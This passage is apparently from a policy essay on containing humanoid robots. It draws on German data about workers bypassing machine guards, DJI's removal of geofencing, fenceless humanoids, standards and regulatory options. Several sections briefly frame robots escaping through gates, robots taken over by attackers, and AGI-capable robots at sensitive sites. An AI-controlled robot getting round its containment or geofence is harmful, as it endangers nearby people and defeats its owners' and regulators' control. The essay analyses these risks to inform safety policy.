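Most laboratory escapes came from carelessness or poor maintenance. In factories, workers also disable safeguards on purpose, usually to work faster. Even a strong fence is of little use if people leave the gate open, so containment depends on the robot's owner as well as on the robot's skill.

### Why workers bypass machine guards

The best evidence comes from Germany, where accident insurers study the machines in the companies they insure. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports two surveys for HVBG, the insurers' federation at the time. In one, 940 people, mostly safety experts, estimated how often workers in metalworking companies bypass protective devices such as interlocked gates. In the other, inspectors described 202 cases of bypassing they had found in factories, with the machine operator's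 help where possible.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports an average estimate that workers bypassed just under 37% of protective devices, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The estimates were opinions, since nobody counted the devices. Company safety engineers, who probably knew their own factories best, put the share at just under a third.

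People mainly wanted to save time. In the full report from HVBG (now part of DGUV), 43% of the reasons respondents gave in their own words were about faster work, time pressure or higher output. Operators in the 202 cases also often wanted a better view of the work, and about 9% said the job required the bypass. Managers tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases. Operators rated the danger at 2.5 on average and inspectors at 4.2, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

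When workers disabled a safeguard for a special job, such as setting up the machine, they left it disabled during normal operation in more than two-thirds of cases, even though restoring it was usually quick.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. In the wood and metal industries, the estimate was 39.6%. The drop from the earlier survey's 37% does not show an improvement, because the newer survey covered more industries and asked about machines instead of devices. Still, 57% of respondents thought bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years, while 19% thought it had become more common.

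| Type of safeguard | Respondents who said workers bypass it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked gates | 45% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32% |
| Devices such as light barriers | 15% |

Light barriers are the safeguard that workers bypass least, probably because they get in the way least, but they can't physically hold a robot. Workers bypass gates most, and a gate is often a robot's easiest way out. Bypassing a gate's interlock may leave the gate in place, so it would still stop a robot that merely bumped into it. But if a robot opened the gate, that would no longer shut the robot down.

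Managers seem to influence bypassing. Where they tolerated it, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere, and twice as many reported an accident caused by it. Some of this gap may exist because managers are more likely to notice bypassing where it is common. Estimates were also higher at companies with fewer than 50 employees (37% of machines) than at those with at least 250 (23%). Households have no safety officer, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

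### How drones lost their no-fly zones

Manufacturers can also remove limits from products they have already sold. In 2013 the Chinese drone maker DJI introduced geofencing, software that stopped its drones from flying in restricted areas such as those around airports and prisons. In January 2025 it replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings that pilots can ignore, after making similar changes in several European countries the year before (DJI, 2025).

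DJI explained that aviation law makes the pilot responsible, and that no regulator had chosen to require geofencing in over a decade. The limit also delayed pilots, who could get instant approval from an automated American system and then have to wait for somebody at DJI to review a second application. According to DroneXL (2025), which summarises an interview with DJI's head of global policy, Adam Welsh, about half of American urban areas are in controlled airspace, so even a roof inspection could need both approvals. Rescue teams faced the same delays. DJI also had to employ staff around the clock to handle the applications, though it says saving money was not a primary consideration.

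Geofencing can stop careless and clueless pilots, though Welsh argued that it was never going to stop a bad actor. Many people who fly drones where they shouldn't are not bad actors. The US Forest Service, which reports 49 detections and intercepts of drones in one day over two of the Los Angeles fires, describes the pilots it encounters as often "criminal, careless or clueless".

Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* quotes Brendan Schulman, who used to hold Welsh's job: geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". DJI says there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the change, but it was judging its own decision after a year at most. A DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles a few days before the American change, so the change cannot have caused the collision.

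A robot maker could remove a software limit on speed or location from every robot it had sold with a single update. It would have a reason to do so if customers complained about the limit and no law required it.

### Why humanoids are leaving their cells

Agility Robotics keeps the Digit robots it has deployed behind barriers, but it designed Digit 5 to work without them. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says a warehouse can't take 150 robots if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those figures are in feet, 150 enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

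Agility also needs to grow. In 2025 it had revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million. In November 2026 it joined the Nasdaq and raised about $465 million, partly to expand deployments, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

Fences also get in the way of tasks that robots and people do together. Suppose a robot hands a worker 200 parts in an eight-hour shift, and opening and closing the gate takes 20 seconds each time. The worker would spend about 67 minutes a day on the gate, and so would have the same motive as the German machine operators. A hatch would be quicker, but it wouldn't work for a robot that has to hold a patient's arm or steady a plank while somebody drives in the screws.

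Taking down the fence is not enough for work that involves touching people. Agility Robotics describes its goal as "cooperative safety", in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance. A robot that stops whenever somebody comes close can't help a patient out of bed. To do that safely, a robot has to tell helpful contact from harmful contact, which is harder than avoiding contact.

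### What replaces the fence

Digit 5 uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. Koetsier reports that another company, FORT Robotics, is adding a handheld stop control and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. Agility Robotics says that developers should measure how often AI safety functions fail, and keep monitoring them after deployment in case their performance gets worse.

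The company reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at nine customer sites. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody was injured in that time. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, then

*chance of no injuries in 65,000 hours = e^(−65,000 × r)*

This chance is 5% when *r* is about one injury per 22,000 hours, so even a record with no injuries could not rule out that rate with much confidence. At that rate, 150 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would injure about 14 people a year. The existing Digits also worked behind barriers, so their record is weak evidence of how safe Digit 5 will be without barriers.

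In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues for a stricter test, in which a company must show how its robots learn from every failure and unexpected situation. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving cars in building the systems for this. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it would benefit if humanoid makers agreed.

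All these measures are meant to protect people nearby. They would do little to contain a robot in an empty warehouse at night, when its sensors have no people to detect and nobody is there to press the stop control. A fence also delays a robot that is leaving, and the new systems don't replace that function. An owner who takes down the fence could partly compensate by locking the building's outer doors and fitting an alarm that sounds when a robot leaves its work area.

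Homes are a later goal for Agility, and Diez says the way there is through industry. Other companies want to move faster. Koetsier expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, and reports large pre-orders at Agility, Boston Dynamics and 1X, which makes a humanoid for homes. Pre-orders are evidence that people want such robots, but not of how many have reached homes or how well they work there. Cass notes that homes have children, pets, clutter and changing light, and Agility Robotics accepts that companies will need much more evidence of safety before robots work there.

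### Standards and the law

The standards for this move are unfinished. Agility Robotics is helping to write ISO 25785-1, a draft standard for industrial robots that have to balance, and an American technical report on the same subject. Neither will set the requirements for home robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies were about physical safety. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, which matters more if the danger is someone taking over the robot.

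China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, a 70 kg robot has about 9 joules of kinetic energy, a ninth of what it has at a normal walking pace.

Under the same standards, a robot should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up rigid objects with one arm, and at least 85% for objects that bend or break easily. E Lei, who led the standards work at one of the organisations that drafted them, describes such figures as minimums that robots may exceed. These requirements make sense for customers who want robots that work, but the standards therefore encourage the dexterity that makes latches and bolts less effective, even as they limit speed near people.

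In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027, but its limit on a machine's movement space would hardly constrain a home robot. The German surveys also suggest that rules for new products have limited effect. About half of the 202 machines inspectors examined carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, but people had still bypassed their safeguards.

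### How many robots there could be

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but they do not trust the trend because the base was so small. They also considered what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027.

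| Humanoids per year | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Production in 2025 |
| 500,000 | The most that the present supply of precision gears allows |
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable by the end of 2030 |
| 5–10 million | Plausible by the end of 2030 if gear production expands aggressively |
| Over 15 million | Possible by the end of 2030 only if things go unusually well |

The gears, called reducers, let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many, so the most dexterous robots may remain scarcer than the table suggests. But Denain and Rivière note that better software often makes up for simpler hands.

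New factories also take time to build, at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West, so regulators would have some warning of a surge in humanoids. They might have much less warning with industrial arms, because companies already make about 570,000 of them a year and an update can give an installed arm new skills.

### The dispute over restrictions

Vermeer and colleagues think that the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer able to run artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Such robots might need to be banned from some sensitive places. At the most critical sites, such as military command centres, they would ban even robots that only vacuum floors, because the risk of spying and sabotage far outweighs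 the labour saved.

Vermeer and colleagues are much less confident about wider restrictions, and find few if any that would not harm economic competitiveness. People would first have to agree that a ban's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Malicious builders would ignore it, and law-abiding companies might design robots that met its wording but not its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues also fear that Chinese companies could dominate the robot market, which would add to US security risks. A rule that held back only American manufacturers could therefore increase those risks.

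Supporters of wider use point to the work robots could do. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* says Digit's first uses address labour shortages in factories, warehouses and distribution centres. E Lei's organisation wants humanoids to take over dirty, dangerous and dull jobs, which could prevent many injuries.

These are good reasons to use robots, but not always good reasons to remove fences. A robot that handles hot metal inside a fenced cell already keeps a worker out of danger. In a hospital, though, a fence would prevent most of the robot's useful work. How much useful work a restriction prevents therefore depends heavily on the job, which supports Vermeer and colleagues' view that restrictions should usually depend on the context.

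They also expect inspection to be hard to scale. If each inspector visited eight homes a day for 220 days a year, inspecting 3 million new robots once each would take about 1,700 inspectors, and 10 million would take about 5,700. Governments could reduce the work by making owners bring robots to a testing station, as many countries do with cars. But a station test would not show whether the owner locks the door at home, and the next software update could make the results out of date.

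### Comparing the options

| Option | What a regulator would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced use only | Whether the fence is there and its interlocks work | Rules out homes and most care work |
| Exclusion zones around sensitive sites | Whether robots stay out | Protects nobody outside the zones |
| Licensing by ability | What the robot and its AI model can do together | Needs new tests after updates |
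| Liability | Nothing in advance, as courts assign blame afterwards | Some harms exceed what the owner can pay |

A rule that robots must stay behind fences is the easiest to understand, and an inspector can see whether a factory follows it. But it would still need enforcement. If the German estimates are right, a company with 50 machines would on average have five whose safeguards are permanently bypassed. The rule would suit robots that work alone with powerful tools, since their owners lose little by keeping the fence.

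Exclusion zones cost the economy less, because they affect only a few places. The keep-away signals that Vermeer and colleagues propose could mark zones around sites such as oil refineries. DJI's history with geofencing suggests that manufacturers may drop such a feature unless the law requires it. Someone who has taken over a robot could also make it ignore the signal, so the site would still need its own gates and guards. Guarding a few hundred refineries and command centres is at least more realistic than inspecting millions of homes.

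Licensing by ability deals most directly with growing dexterity. A regulator could build on the latch-opening rating suggested by the comparison with biosafety levels and require a licence above a certain rating. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that putting a model in a robot body can change its risks, and that managing them requires coordination between several companies in the supply chain. A regulator could borrow from the Chinese standards, which include a simulated environment for testing different companies' robots on the same tasks. Those tests measure whether a robot is good enough to work, but the same scores could show when it is skilled enough to need stronger containment.

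Liability leaves the decision with the people who know the job best. Suppose a fence costs its owner $5,000 a year in lost work, and removing it adds a one-in-200 chance each year of an accident that costs $2 million. The expected cost of removing it is $10,000 a year, so an owner who has to pay for accidents should keep the fence. But an owner who thinks the chance is one in 1,000 will remove it, because the expected cost then seems to be only $2,000. The German operators rated the danger far lower than inspectors did, which suggests that this kind of mistake is common. Liability also deters little when the possible damage far exceeds the owner's assets.

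Requiring owners to buy insurance would help with both problems, because an insurer can pay larger claims and has a reason to judge the risk accurately. It could charge more for a robot without a fence, or send someone to check the gate. But this approach has limits. Germany's accident insurers inspect factories and have campaigned for years against bypassing safeguards, yet EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that bypassing still causes an estimated 10,000 injuries a year there.
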